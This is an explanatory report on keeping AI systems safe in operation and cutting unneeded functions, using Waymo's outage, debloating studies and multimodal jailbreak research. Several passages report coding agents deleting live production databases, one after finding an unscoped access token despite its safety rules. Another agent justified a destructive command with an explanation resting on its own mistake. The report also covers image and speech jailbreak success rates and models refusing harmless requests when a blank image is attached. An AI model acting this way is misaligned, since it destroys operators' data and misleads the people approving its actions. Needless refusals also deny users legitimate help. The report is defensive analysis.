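Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. After a hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transport authority, said that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

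Slow confirmations can't account for everything, because firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car in the way more than two hours before the surge in requests.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. He seems largely right, although the design contributed. A car that stops when it is unsure has failed closed, which is sensible for one car on a quiet street but dangerous for dozens at junctions that ambulances need. The cars also had to wait until somebody answered, however long it took. Waymo acknowledges that it introduced the confirmations as an early precaution and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

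Since then, the company has added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests to staff and rely more on their own software. SFMTA wants regulators to go further and require emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the new capacity is enough. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although the company had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

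The retailer could run into the same problem on a small scale. Suppose the chatbot has 300 conversations an hour and normally passes 5% of them, or 15, to staff, who can handle 20. If the order database fails and half of all customers need a person, staff get 150 conversations an hour and the queue grows by 130 an hour. The chatbot therefore needs a second fallback for when staff are overloaded, such as telling customers that order tracking is down, taking an email address and ending the conversation.

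### An agent that deleted a live database

Waymo's cars requested help when they needed it, but a programming agent did not when it deleted the live database of PocketOS in late April 2026. Car rental businesses use PocketOS's software to manage bookings, payments and customer records. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task it ran into a credential that didn't match, the kind of obstacle that can push agents towards more powerful tools. It decided to solve the problem by deleting the storage, found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to complete the deletion in nine seconds.

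The token belonged to PocketOS's account with Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers can limit a token to one project or workspace, but this token covered the entire account. He concedes that Railway's sign-up flow for tokens made the broadest choice the easiest. Customers who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command through the programming interface, where deletion took effect immediately.

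PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote in a post quoted by Information Age that the company had given the agent explicit safety rules. The rules were text for the model to follow, and nothing outside the model enforced them. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

At first PocketOS could restore only a backup with large gaps. The command had also made Railway's backups appear unavailable. But Railway keeps separate copies off site in case of disasters, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. PocketOS could not have counted on this recovery. When another customer lost a database on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent.

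Railway now delays all such deletions by 48 hours, whichever route the command takes, and delays the deletion of backups too. It also plans to make clearer how much access each token gives. Abdelwahab writes that the same thing can't happen again. That may be true of deleting a whole storage volume, but an agent with access to everything in an account could presumably still overwrite the records inside it. A token restricted to a test environment would have protected the live data from both deletion and overwriting, as long as the agent couldn't find a more powerful token.

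### Limiting and stopping a faulty agent

Limits on time and spending apply from the moment an agent starts. Software outside the model can end a session after, for example, 20 tool calls, five minutes or £1 of computing. This stops an agent from repeating a failing step all night, but not from doing damage in nine seconds. A limit can also leave a task half finished. If the session ends after the chatbot has cancelled an order but before it has refunded the payment, the customer has neither the goods nor the money.

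Losses can add up even when each action is limited. If refunds are capped at £50 each, a thief who obtains a hundred of them can take £5,000. A £500 daily limit on the system's total refunds would reduce the loss, but if a thief used it up in the morning, staff would have to handle honest customers' refunds for the rest of the day.

The next safeguard is to stage the agent's actions or make them reversible. Railway's website, for instance, collects changes and shows them to the user before they take effect. The retailer could hold each refund for an hour before sending the money, and mark cancelled orders as cancelled instead of erasing them. Staging fails if the agent can bypass it, as happened at Railway. A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that a customer has already read.

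A circuit breaker stops a whole type of action when a measurement goes out of range. It might trip after five failed calls in a row to the order database, wait a minute, let one trial call through and resume if that call succeeds. To catch errors of judgement, it has to measure something other than failed calls, such as refunds per hour. If refunds reach three times their usual level, the breaker switches off the refund tool until a member of staff has investigated.

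The threshold is hard to choose. A patient thief can stay just below it, honest returns may triple in the week after Christmas, and an attacker who wants to shut the service down can trip the breaker deliberately. But without a breaker, people have to notice the problem and agree on what to do. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged.

### What human approval can catch

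When the remaining actions are too risky to automate, the agent has to ask a person. ETSI only recommends designing for human oversight (provision 5.1.4-1), but where an organisation relies on oversight to control a risk, provision 5.1.4-3 requires it to "design, develop, verify and maintain" technical measures that make the oversight work. Meeting that requirement probably takes more than an "approve" button.

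*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by alexeyondata, the owner of an online course platform, describes approval working once and then failing within about an hour. In February 2026, he was using the programming agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a list of everything it manages, but he had left that list on his old computer, so the agent began to build a second copy of everything. He saw a suspiciously long list of new resources, asked why, and stopped the agent.

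He then told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and fetched the old list. The agent loaded that list without his noticing, and the list covered the real platform. The agent then proposed using Terraform to destroy what Terraform had created, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items one by one. That sounded logical to him, so he let it run the command, which removed the live platform, including two and a half years of students' work.

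He was paying attention and knew the system well, but he didn't know that the list had changed. He judged the command by the agent's explanation, which rested on the agent's own mistake. An approver who sees only the agent's summary is a correlated safeguard in the sense of the formula above, because the error that produces a bad action also produces a reassuring description of it. Ordinary software should therefore generate what the approver sees. For a refund, it could show the amount, the original payment and the customer's earlier refunds, taken directly from the database.

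Staff who approve refunds can also develop approval fatigue. Suppose the chatbot sends them 100 refunds a day and one in 500 is fraudulent. They would see a fraudulent one about every five days, and after hundreds of harmless requests they may stop reading. Careful checks of two minutes each would take more than three hours a day. If the retailer requires approval only above £50 and that leaves ten requests a day, the checks take 20 minutes. Thieves may then stay below £50, so the limit on the daily total has to remain.

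The retailer can test its reviewers much as it tests its detectors, by occasionally slipping in a fake refund request that they should refuse. If they approve it, the retailer knows that it is sending them too many requests or showing them too little information. As a stricter remedy, the owner of the course platform no longer lets his agent execute Terraform commands, and he reads every plan and runs it himself. That is practical for one person's infrastructure, but it would defeat the purpose of a support chatbot.

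### Rollback and restoration

Rollback replaces a faulty version of a model, prompt or setting with an earlier one. The fraud detection company hosts its own model, so it can keep the previous version ready. It also has to restore the software that worked with that version. If the new software sends amounts in pence and the old model uses pounds, the rollback causes a new failure. Rolling back may also reopen a weakness that the update had fixed.

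The retailer can restore its own prompts and tool settings, but it can return to an older model only while the provider still offers that model. ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, that Developers help operators cope with model changes, for example through versioned interfaces (provision 5.4.1-3). Rollback also doesn't undo past actions. If a faulty prompt caused 40 wrong refunds, restoring the old prompt prevents more, but the retailer needs its logs to find those 40.

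Restoring data is the last resort. Provision 5.2.1-3.1 only recommends that System Operators be able to return to a "known good state", while Provision 5.2.2-5 requires Developers and System Operators to create, test and maintain a recovery plan. The difference is slightly odd, because a recovery plan needs a good state to restore, but in practice a proper test of the plan would reveal a missing backup.

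It is hard to confirm that an AI system's backup is "known good". If an attacker planted a false memory in an agent three weeks ago, last night's backup contains it too. The retailer would have to keep older copies and find out when the memory first appeared. Restoring an older copy also loses more legitimate data. Even with a nightly backup at 2 am, a deletion at 11 pm would erase 21 hours of orders, which the retailer would have to reconstruct from payment records and confirmation emails.

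Backups can also be lost with the original. On the course platform, the command that destroyed the database also deleted its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that the owner could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He and PocketOS both recovered from copies they did not control. Others may be less fortunate. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the reported loss of months of work.

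The course platform's owner now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and has switched on deletion protection in two places. Every night, a script builds a new database from the latest backup, runs a simple query on it and keeps it as a spare. The query only checks that the backup opens, so errors in its contents could go unnoticed. The retailer could also compare the restored orders with the day's card payments, which would also expose records that an agent had changed rather than deleted.

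## The argument that unneeded functions raise risk

Every function of the chatbot needs input checks, limits and a plan for failure. An unneeded function requires the same work without any benefit. If the retailer skips that work, an attacker may be the first to examine the function closely. ETSI's only explanation of its rule on superfluous functionalities is the example of a multimodal model, but security engineers have argued for simpler systems since the 1970s.

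### The argument in five steps

1. Each function gives an attacker another way to put something into the system or get something out.
2. Each function has some chance of containing an exploitable flaw.
3. Functions can combine, so two that are harmless separately may be harmful together.
4. People test and watch unused functions least, so flaws in them survive longer.
5. An unneeded function brings no benefit to set against these risks.

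Willison's three conditions for data theft illustrate the third step, because an agent can leak data only if it meets all three.

The risks in the second and third steps grow quickly as a system gains functions. If each function independently has a probability *p* of an exploitable flaw, the chance of at least one flaw in *n* functions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for repeated attacks. The number of possible pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The table uses a *p* of 2% and, in the last column, also a 0.1% chance of a harmful combination for each pair. Both figures are only illustrations.

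| Functions | Chance of at least one flaw | Possible pairs | Chance of a flaw or a harmful pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 10 | 10.5% |
| 20 | 33% | 190 | 45% |

The fourth step is true mainly of functions that people have forgotten. A function that the retailer remembers but doesn't use is unusually easy to monitor, because any use of it is suspicious. If no customer should be able to send the chatbot an image, the first image sent can trigger an alarm.

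The fifth step leaves out the cost of removal. If an unneeded function has a 2% chance of causing a £5,000 loss, it costs £100 on average. Removing it is worthwhile if the work takes a developer ten minutes, but not if it takes three days.

### When the assumptions are false

A system's functions are never fully independent, because they share code, servers and often a model. With 20 functions that each have a 2% chance of being flawed, the chance of at least one flaw would be 33% if the functions were independent. It would be 2% if all 20 depended on one component and were either all flawed or all sound, and 40% (20 × 2%) if no two flaws ever occurred together. The true figure must lie between 2% and 40%. Sharing lowers the chance of having any flaw, but a flaw in a shared component affects everything that uses it.

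Functions also differ in risk. Suppose a system has 20 functions. One opens files from strangers and has a 20% chance of a flaw, and the other 19 have a 0.1% chance each. The chance of at least one flaw is about 21.5%. Removing the 19 safer functions lowers it only to 20%, while removing the risky one lowers it to 1.9%. A developer who counts functions instead of assessing them could do a lot of work and barely reduce the risk.

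Unneeded functions add less risk when the needed ones are already likely to have an exploitable flaw. In the table, going from 5 functions to 20 raised the risk from 9.6% to 33%. If the five needed functions had a 60% chance of an exploitable flaw, adding the other 15 would raise it only to about 70%. A public chatbot is probably closer to this second case, because its chat window has to accept any text a stranger types.

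Adding a function can't lower the chance that a system has at least one flaw, whatever each function's chance of having one, as long as the other functions stay the same. The argument depends on this condition, but it can fail. Adding a safeguard can make the other functions safer, and removing code can change the code that remains.

### From simple mechanisms to least functionality

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which support the argument. The first, economy of mechanism, means keeping the parts that protect a system small and simple. Honest users don't look for unintended ways in, so normal use doesn't reveal them. Someone has to inspect the protective parts closely, which is practical only if they are small. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* likewise describes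 a simpler design as "easier to test and validate". The second principle, least privilege, limits the damage from an accident or error.

Neither principle quite requires anyone to remove unneeded functions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made this a separate rule, called least functionality, in its catalogue of security controls. Control CM-7 requires an organisation to configure a system to provide only the capabilities it has defined as essential, and to prohibit or restrict the functions, network ports, software and services it has listed. An additional control requires regular reviews to find and disable unnecessary ones. CM-7 is stricter than ETSI's duty to "manage" the risk. It also makes the organisation write down what it needs, so any function that nobody considered is off by default.

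In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays that select controls from the catalogue and adapt them for AI systems. It planned separate overlays for generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, so the retailer and the fraud detection company would use different ones. CM-7 is easiest to apply to the ordinary software in both systems. For example, an administrator can list a server's open ports and close them one at a time. The control is harder to apply to a language model because nobody can list everything the model can do.

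Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing gave the argument a more careful measure than a count in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). They counted the methods, channels and data items through which an attacker can send something into a system or get something out, and weighted each one:

contribution = damage potential / attacker's effort

They estimated the damage potential of a method from the privileges it runs with, and the effort from the access rights an attacker must first obtain. Suppose the retailer scores both from 1 to 5 and divides damage potential by effort. A refund tool with a damage potential of 5 and an effort of 1, because any visitor can trigger it, contributes 5 to the attack surface. If only logged-in staff can trigger it, the effort rises to 5 and the contribution falls to 1, the same as a harmless product search open to everyone. The retailer can therefore reduce its attack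 surface considerably without removing any functions. But the scores depend on judgement, and the metric measures opportunities for attack rather than the number of flaws, so a well-written system with a large attack surface may be safer than a carelessly written one with a small surface.

### Log4Shell

The best-known recent case of a dangerous unneeded function is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. Its lookup feature replaced certain expressions in a log message with values, such as the version of Java in use. In 2013 the project added a lookup that could fetch objects from other servers. Few users needed it, but it was on by default and worked on text from strangers.

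Programs log much of what strangers send, such as usernames and browser names. An attacker who got a suitable expression into a log could make the server fetch and run the attacker's code. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

All five steps of the argument apply. The lookup let attackers get in through logged text, and the public did not notice the flaw for eight years. Logging a stranger's text is dangerous only when combined with something in the logger that acts on it. Most users got no benefit from the lookup.

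The project's first fix restricted the lookup, but researchers found a way around it within days. The next version stopped replacing expressions in log messages and switched off the remote lookup by default. Administrators who couldn't update could delete the one file that contained the lookup, and most programs went on logging as before.

The Log4j case is less useful as evidence of how often unneeded functions cause harm, because it is famous for having gone so badly. Most little-used features never lead to anything comparable. Many organisations also couldn't have followed a rule to remove unneeded functions, because Log4j came inside products they had bought and they didn't know they were running it.

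### What happens when researchers remove unused code

In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) studied 15 containers used to train, tune or serve machine-learning models. A container is a package that holds a program and the software it needs. The researchers ran each container's task, recorded which files it opened, and deleted the rest. This shrank the containers by 36% to 80%. Three containers they tested afterwards were as accurate as before.

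The number of known vulnerabilities fell by 66% to 99%. The results look less impressive when the published counts for all 15 containers are added up by severity:

| Severity | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 250 | 197 | 21% |
| High | 2,219 | 1,270 | 43% |
| Medium | 11,953 | 2,343 | 80% |
| Low | 4,620 | 875 | 81% |
| Negligible | 935 | 28 | 97% |
| All | 19,977 | 4,713 | 76% |

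Some containers started from the same image, so the totals count certain flaws more than once. Even so, nearly four in five critical vulnerabilities were in files that the task used, so removing unneeded files could not eliminate them.

Part of the reduction may also come from how scanners count vulnerabilities. In one container that served a model, 462 of the 887 vulnerabilities belonged to linux-libc-dev, a package of header files used to compile software. Scanners list flaws in the Linux kernel against this package, but a container runs on its host's kernel, so deleting the headers shortens the list without making the machine much safer. The count without that package still fell from 425 to 8, although a scan doesn't show how many of the other flaws an attacker could have reached.

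The amount of unused material was a poor guide to the risk it posed. Shrinking that container by 53% eliminated 99% of its known vulnerabilities, while shrinking another by 76% eliminated only 66%. Machine-learning packages took up most of the space but had few reported flaws. Zhang and colleagues couldn't say whether these packages are more secure or whether fewer people have examined them.

Removing code is also least necessary for known vulnerabilities. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) points out that applying a patch generally takes less work and is less risky. Removal would be most useful against undiscovered flaws, but its benefits there are "highly circumstantial", and a count of known flaws can't show how large those benefits are.

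The most detailed measurements of unused code in AI software barely cover security. In *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025) removed code inside shared libraries instead of deleting whole files. Across ten tasks in four popular frameworks, they cut CPU code by 46% to 72% and GPU code by 66% to 75%, with essentially identical outputs. One image-classification task needed 75% less main memory and ran 45% faster.

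The researchers didn't count vulnerabilities, and much of the code they removed probably posed little danger. At least 80% of the pieces of graphics code they cut were for a different type of graphics processor from the machine's, so the machine could never have loaded them. Whether an attacker can reach code matters more for security than how much code there is.

Deciding what is unused is also difficult. Zhang and Ali-Eldin distinguish code that no use of a program requires, such as instructions the program can never reach, from code that only some uses require. A developer can delete the first kind from every copy, but whether the second kind is needed depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues tried one tool that broke the containers by deleting libraries they needed. The tool they chose instead also missed some files until they modified it.

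A trial run can miss rare cases as well. Suppose the fraud detection company runs its classifier on a day's ordinary payments and deletes every file that the software didn't open. It might delete the file that handles an unusual currency, or one that loads only after an error. This would reduce the system's attack surface but make it worse at handling unexpected inputs, which ETSI also requires it to withstand.

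### When removal helps the attacker

Removing code can even give an attacker new code fragments to exploit. In a code-reuse attack, an attacker who has found a memory flaw makes a program run short fragments of its own code in a harmful order. Several teams had cited a lower fragment count as proof that their code-removal tools improved security. Brown and Pande (2019) tested this assumption in *Is Less Really More?* by applying two such tools to 13 programs, some at three levels of removal severity, for 21 cases in total.

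The number of fragments fell in all 21 cases, by 2% to 84%, but between a third and nearly three quarters of the remaining fragments in each case were new. New fragments appear because the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, arranges the remaining instructions differently when some of the source code is removed. On common processors, an attacker can also start reading in the middle of an instruction and get a different one, so even a small change creates more fragments.

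In four cases, attackers could perform more kinds of operation after the removal than before. The clearest example is libcurl, a library for transferring data. The most aggressive removal cut its fragments by 40%, but the remaining ones covered 10 of the 11 types of operation needed for a practical attack, up from 9. In 11 of the 21 cases, the remaining usable fragments were on average better suited to at least one kind of attack.

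Removal often did no such harm. Aggressive removal from nine small programs never increased the kinds of operation available to an attacker, and usually reduced them. Removal also moved code fragments, so an attack built for the original program would often fail on the trimmed one. Brown and Pande did not measure whether removal had eliminated memory flaws, only what an attacker can do after finding one.

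Their result matters most to a company that edits and recompiles its software. Deleting whole files or disconnecting the chatbot's refund tool doesn't rearrange the instructions in the files that remain. Zhang and Ali-Eldin overwrite unused code with zeros and keep everything else at its old memory address, so their method presumably creates few or no new fragments. More generally, a company should test a system again after removing something, because the remaining parts may have changed.

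### Who decides what is unneeded

Critics can object that "unneeded" has no clear meaning for a general-purpose model. Companies buy such a model because it can do things they didn't plan for. A customer may write to a company's chatbot in Polish, ask it to compare the weights of two tables, or ask it to explain the returns policy in plainer words. Nobody listed these abilities as requirements, but customers benefit from them.

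The objection is much stronger for the model than for the system around it. The retailer can't list every skill the model needs, but it can list the chatbot's tasks and work out the inputs, tools and permissions they require. This follows CM-7's method of starting from what is essential. Product advice and order tracking need text, a product search and read access to orders, but not audio, file uploads or permission to change prices.

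Some functions will still be hard to classify as needed or unneeded. A customer with a damaged table may want to send a photo, and a blind customer may prefer to speak. Whether image or audio input is superfluous depends on which service the retailer decides to offer, so recording the decision and its reasons is more useful than searching for the correct answer. The argument is much less useful for skills inside the model that nobody can list or easily remove.

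### Safeguards are functions too

A strict rule that fewer functions are always safer would count against functions that help protect a system. An injection detector reads text from attackers and can have its own flaws. Cloudflare's outage began with a file for its bot detection system. Log4j was there partly for security, because logs help to reveal attacks, and ETSI requires System Operators to log system and user actions.

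The argument survives because a safeguard changes the risk of the other functions. Take the 20 functions with a 2% chance of a flaw each, and suppose a safeguard halves each of those chances but has a 2% chance of an exploitable flaw itself. The total risk falls from 33% to 20%, so the safeguard is worth having. The benefit shrinks with each further safeguard of the same kind:

| Safeguards | Chance of at least one exploitable flaw |
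|---|---|
| 0 | 33.2% |
| 1 | 19.8% |
| 2 | 13.1% |
| 3 | 10.5% |
| 4 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 10.7% |

The fifth safeguard makes the system slightly less safe. In practice the turning point would probably come sooner, because similar safeguards tend to miss the same attacks, so each new one cuts the remaining risk from attacks by less than half. A safeguard therefore needs to be justified like any other function, and the refund cap is easy to justify.

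### Spare functions in an emergency

A function that is useless on an ordinary day may be valuable when something breaks. The retailer's plain order-tracking page is redundant as long as the chatbot works. Spare copies saved PocketOS's database. A company that removes every redundancy may be unable to recover from a failure.

But a function in the recovery plan has a purpose, so it isn't unneeded, and ETSI's requirement to test the plan means that somebody has to try it. This reasoning doesn't apply to functions that people keep only because they might be useful. If nobody has identified the emergency or tested the function, it may not work when needed, and in the meantime attackers might use it to get in.

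The retailer can keep an emergency function switched off until it is needed. If staff enable it for ten hours a year, attackers can reach it for about 0.1% of the time. This works only if the switch is secure, because an attacker might cause an outage to get the function turned on. The function must also be unreachable while it is off, unlike the access token that PocketOS's agent found.

### What restriction costs

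Restrictions can make a system much less useful, as the AgentDojo results for FIDES showed. Most of that loss came from limiting functions that the tasks used, so it is a reason to choose restrictions carefully. Removing a function that nobody needs does not make the system less useful.

The main danger is misjudging which functions are needed. Suppose the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a year, and in 1% of them a customer wants to send a photo of a damaged product. Without image input, staff spend five minutes on each of these 200 cases, or about 17 hours a year. At £15 an hour that costs £250, which is more than the £100 average yearly loss from a function with a 2% yearly chance of a £5,000 loss. On these figures, image input is needed, and the retailer should secure it instead of removing it.

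Restricting a system too much can also push users toward riskier tools. Employees who lose a feature they rely on may paste customer data into a chatbot that the company hasn't approved and can't monitor. Disabling a function before deleting it is therefore sensible. The retailer could switch off image input for a month, count how many customers ask to send a photo, and switch it back on if more do so than expected.

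## Unused input types, skills and knowledge inside the model

Switching off image input doesn't change the chatbot's model, so it can still process any image that gets through. In ETSI's example of a multimodal model used for only one modality, the risk depends on what an attacker could gain from the extra inputs and how reliably the retailer can close them. The model also has skills and knowledge that the retailer will never use, and the retailer can't block these by closing an input because they have no separate input.

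### Why pictures and sound may be easier to exploit

An attacker who alters a picture can follow the gradient, changing each colour value slightly in whichever direction helps the attack. Text is harder to search this way because the attacker can't change a word by a small amount, the way a brightness of 120 can become 121. The model splits a typed message into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one in a fixed table. For a picture or a recording, a network called an encoder calculates the numbers, which can fall between the table's entries for any two words. The attacker can therefore steer the model more finely with a picture than with a sentence.

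Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that the automated text attacks available at the time couldn't reliably break models trained to refuse harmful requests, even though the researchers could find harmful inputs by brute force. By altering images, however, they easily made multimodal models produce text that the models would normally withhold. A survey, *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), reports that Qi and colleagues also found multimodal models less well defended, and links the weakness to the large number of values in an image.

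The gap between image and text attacks has probably narrowed since. Carlini and colleagues suspected that better text attacks would give an attacker as much control as images do, and the attacks by Nasr and colleagues on twelve defences largely support this. If the retailer reaches its model only through a provider, a thief can't calculate a gradient for it, though an image made with a freely available model may still work. The advantage of images therefore matters most to a company that hosts an openly available model.

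If developers train a model to refuse harmful requests using mainly written examples, it may still comply when such a request arrives as a picture. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models that read images and found that refusals depended mainly on the typed text. When the typed query was neutral, refusal rates ranged from 61% to 100% for images containing harmful words and from 10% to 93% for harmful photographs. Refusal training seems to carry over fairly well to words in an image, but unevenly to what a picture shows.

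Adding an image can also make a model less likely to refuse a harmful typed request. One of the ten models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refused 90.7% of harmful requests without an image and 76.9% with a harmful image. In about half the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the image before complying. Five other models refused more than 90% of harmful requests whatever the image was.

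### Attack success by type of input

Recent comparisons don't consistently find that attacks through pictures or speech work better than text attacks on the same model, which suggests that these inputs aren't always the weak point.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) used 726 prompts that professional red-teamers had written to draw out harmful content. Half were text alone, and the other half were equivalents that combined text with an image. People rated the answers without knowing which model or type of prompt had produced them. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) converted three known text attacks to speech with a speech generator and played them to five models that accept both text and sound.

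Ford and colleagues measured the share of prompts that led to any harmful content. Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied.

| Test | Model | Text | Images or speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, images | GPT-5 | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Ford and colleagues, images | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19–20% | 19–20% |
| Ford and colleagues, images | Qwen Omni | 33.5% | 35.4% |
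| Ford and colleagues, images | Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues, AutoDAN-Turbo attack | Average of five | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Chen and colleagues, PAP attack | Average of five | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Chen and colleagues, ReNeLLM attack | Average of five | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Text did about as well as the alternative or better in every row. Chen and colleagues also tried four attacks that other researchers had designed for sound, and the best averaged only 0.62.

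By contrast, *RedVox* (2026) found that models were more vulnerable to harmful requests made in speech than in text, either alone or accompanied by other sounds. Between 10% and 44% of replies to spoken requests were unsafe or controversial. In the open models, just adding silence or noise to a written request raised the share of such replies, by up to 20% for a model called Voxtral.

The two results may be compatible. Chen and colleagues started from elaborate attacks that researchers had developed for text, and some of these work less well when read aloud. With plain harmful requests, however, the models refused outright less often when the request was spoken (74%) than when it was written (90%), though they hardly ever gave a harmful answer in either case.

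Chen and colleagues also offer a theory of when a text attack will work as speech. Developers train a model to represent a spoken sentence much as it represents the same sentence in writing. Let *δ* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of representations, a measure that is zero when they have the same distribution. The chance of a harmful answer can then differ between speech and text by at most:

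√(*δ*/2)

For the PAP attack on the Qwen2.5-Omni-7B model, the researchers estimated *δ* at 0.02, which allows a difference of at most √0.01, or 0.10. The bound also applies to average scores between 0 and 1, and the scores were 0.84 for text and 0.75 for speech, a difference of 0.09. For ReNeLLM, *δ* was 3.33, which gives a limit of about 1.29. This limit rules nothing out, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. ReNeLLM relies on written formatting that reading aloud distorts, and its score on this model fell from 0.62 for text to 0.36 for speech.

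The better a model understands speech, the more its speech input shares the weaknesses of its text input. By the same reasoning, refusals should carry over too, so a second input on a very good model should resist attacks about as well as the first.

For the retailer, though, how much risk a second input type adds matters more than which type is weaker. An attacker might be able to send GPT-5 each request both as text and as an image. If every request that succeeds as text also succeeds as an image, the attacker succeeds with 27.4% of requests, barely more than with text alone. If text and images succeed on entirely different requests, the attacker succeeds with 53.6% (26.2% + 27.4%). The true rate could be anywhere in this range, because the averages don't measure how much the two sets of requests overlap.

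These tests also leave out the attack that pictures are, in theory, best suited to. Ford and colleagues used images that people had made or chosen, and Chen and colleagues gave the attacker no access to the models' internals. Neither team tested a whole chatbot with safeguards around the model. If the retailer's injection detector checks only typed messages, it will miss an instruction written inside a picture, however well the model resists image attacks.

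An extra input can cause trouble without any attacker. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on harmless requests, first as text alone and then with a blank image attached:

| Harmless requests, 100 of each kind | Refused as text | Refused with a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 2% |
| Sound harmful but aren't | 12% | 63% |
| On the same topics as harmful requests | 3% | 36% |

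Most of the retailer's customers ask neutral questions and would notice nothing. But a customer who asks how to kill the woodworm in a table and attaches a photo might get a refusal that the same question wouldn't get without the photo. If the retailer accepts photos, it should repeat its text tests with images attached. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) applies this idea on a large scale, converting 972 requests into 24 combinations of input types to see whether a model treats them consistently.

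### Closing an input the chatbot doesn't need

Closing an image input usually takes little effort, though the evidence doesn't show that leaving it open is a grave danger. Sotiropoulos advises the chatbot's developer to begin with the threat model and ask what could happen if someone gave images to a model that the system uses only for language. This step helps the retailer identify what to close but doesn't block anything. He then recommends guardrails or blocking at the programming interface, and suggests that model providers offer a separate interface for customers who need only text. The retailer could also pick a model without image input.

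| Measure | What happens to an image | Mistake that undoes the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore images | The model still processes it | Somebody rewrites the prompt and drops the instruction |
| Filter in the retailer's software | The software rejects it | A new app or tool reaches the model by another route |
| Provider's text-only interface | The provider rejects it | A programmer switches to the full interface to get some other feature |
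| Model without image input | The model has no means of reading it | An update or a replacement model brings image input back |

An instruction is the weakest of these because it depends on the model following it. The image influences the model before the model can ignore it, as the blank picture influenced Claude.

The retailer's filter should accept plain text and reject everything else. If it instead rejects a list of types, such as images and audio, videos will get through as soon as the provider supports them. The filter also has to check what the tools return, because a supplier's email may contain pictures even if customers can't send any.

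The provider's text-only interface still blocks images when the retailer's filter has a bug, so it's worth using both. The retailer should ask for a credential that is valid only for the text interface. Otherwise a one-line change in its software can reopen the image input, and nobody may notice because the chatbot will still answer text questions.

The retailer shouldn't choose a model for safety just because it lacks image input. The gaps between models on Gray Swan's tracker of prompt injections are far larger than any between text and images in the tests by Ford and colleagues, so a text-only model that is easy to fool with text would be a bad choice.

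Added software can also bring back image and speech input. If a programmer connects a text-only model to a program that transcribes speech, customers can speak to it again. Chen and colleagues point out that all text attacks then work through speech too, because the model receives text in either case. A customer who prefers to speak can often use the dictation function on their own phone, which sends the retailer ordinary text and adds no new input type.

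ETSI requires a new threat analysis whenever somebody adds or updates a setting (provision 5.1.3-1.1). The retailer can support this analysis by sending the chatbot a picture after each release and checking whether the chatbot can describe it. The retailer should run the same check on the spare model it keeps for outages.

For the fraud classifier, an unneeded input is usually a column of data. Sotiropoulos advises removing or disabling features such as location-based predictions if the system analyses only transactions. Suppose the classifier also reads the note a customer can attach to a payment. If the score is a weighted sum, removing that column has the same effect as setting its weight to zero, so nothing a thief writes in the note can change the score. The company can retrain without the column and compare the results. If the new classifier catches just as much fraud, the column gave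 thieves a way to influence the score without improving detection.

### Hiding a skill and removing it

The retailer's language model can probably write software, give medical advice and compose poems. These skills can't be deleted the way a data column can, because no particular input or weight is responsible for any of them.

The usual remedy is to instruct the model in its prompt to discuss only the shop and its products. This hides the model's other skills without removing them. Anyone who gets round the instruction can use the model as a general-purpose assistant at the retailer's expense, and any embarrassing answer will appear under the retailer's name.

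Training the model to refuse other topics goes deeper, but perhaps not much. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who concluded that further training rarely changes what a model can do. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over the existing skills, and a little more training on a suitable task can bring a hidden skill back.

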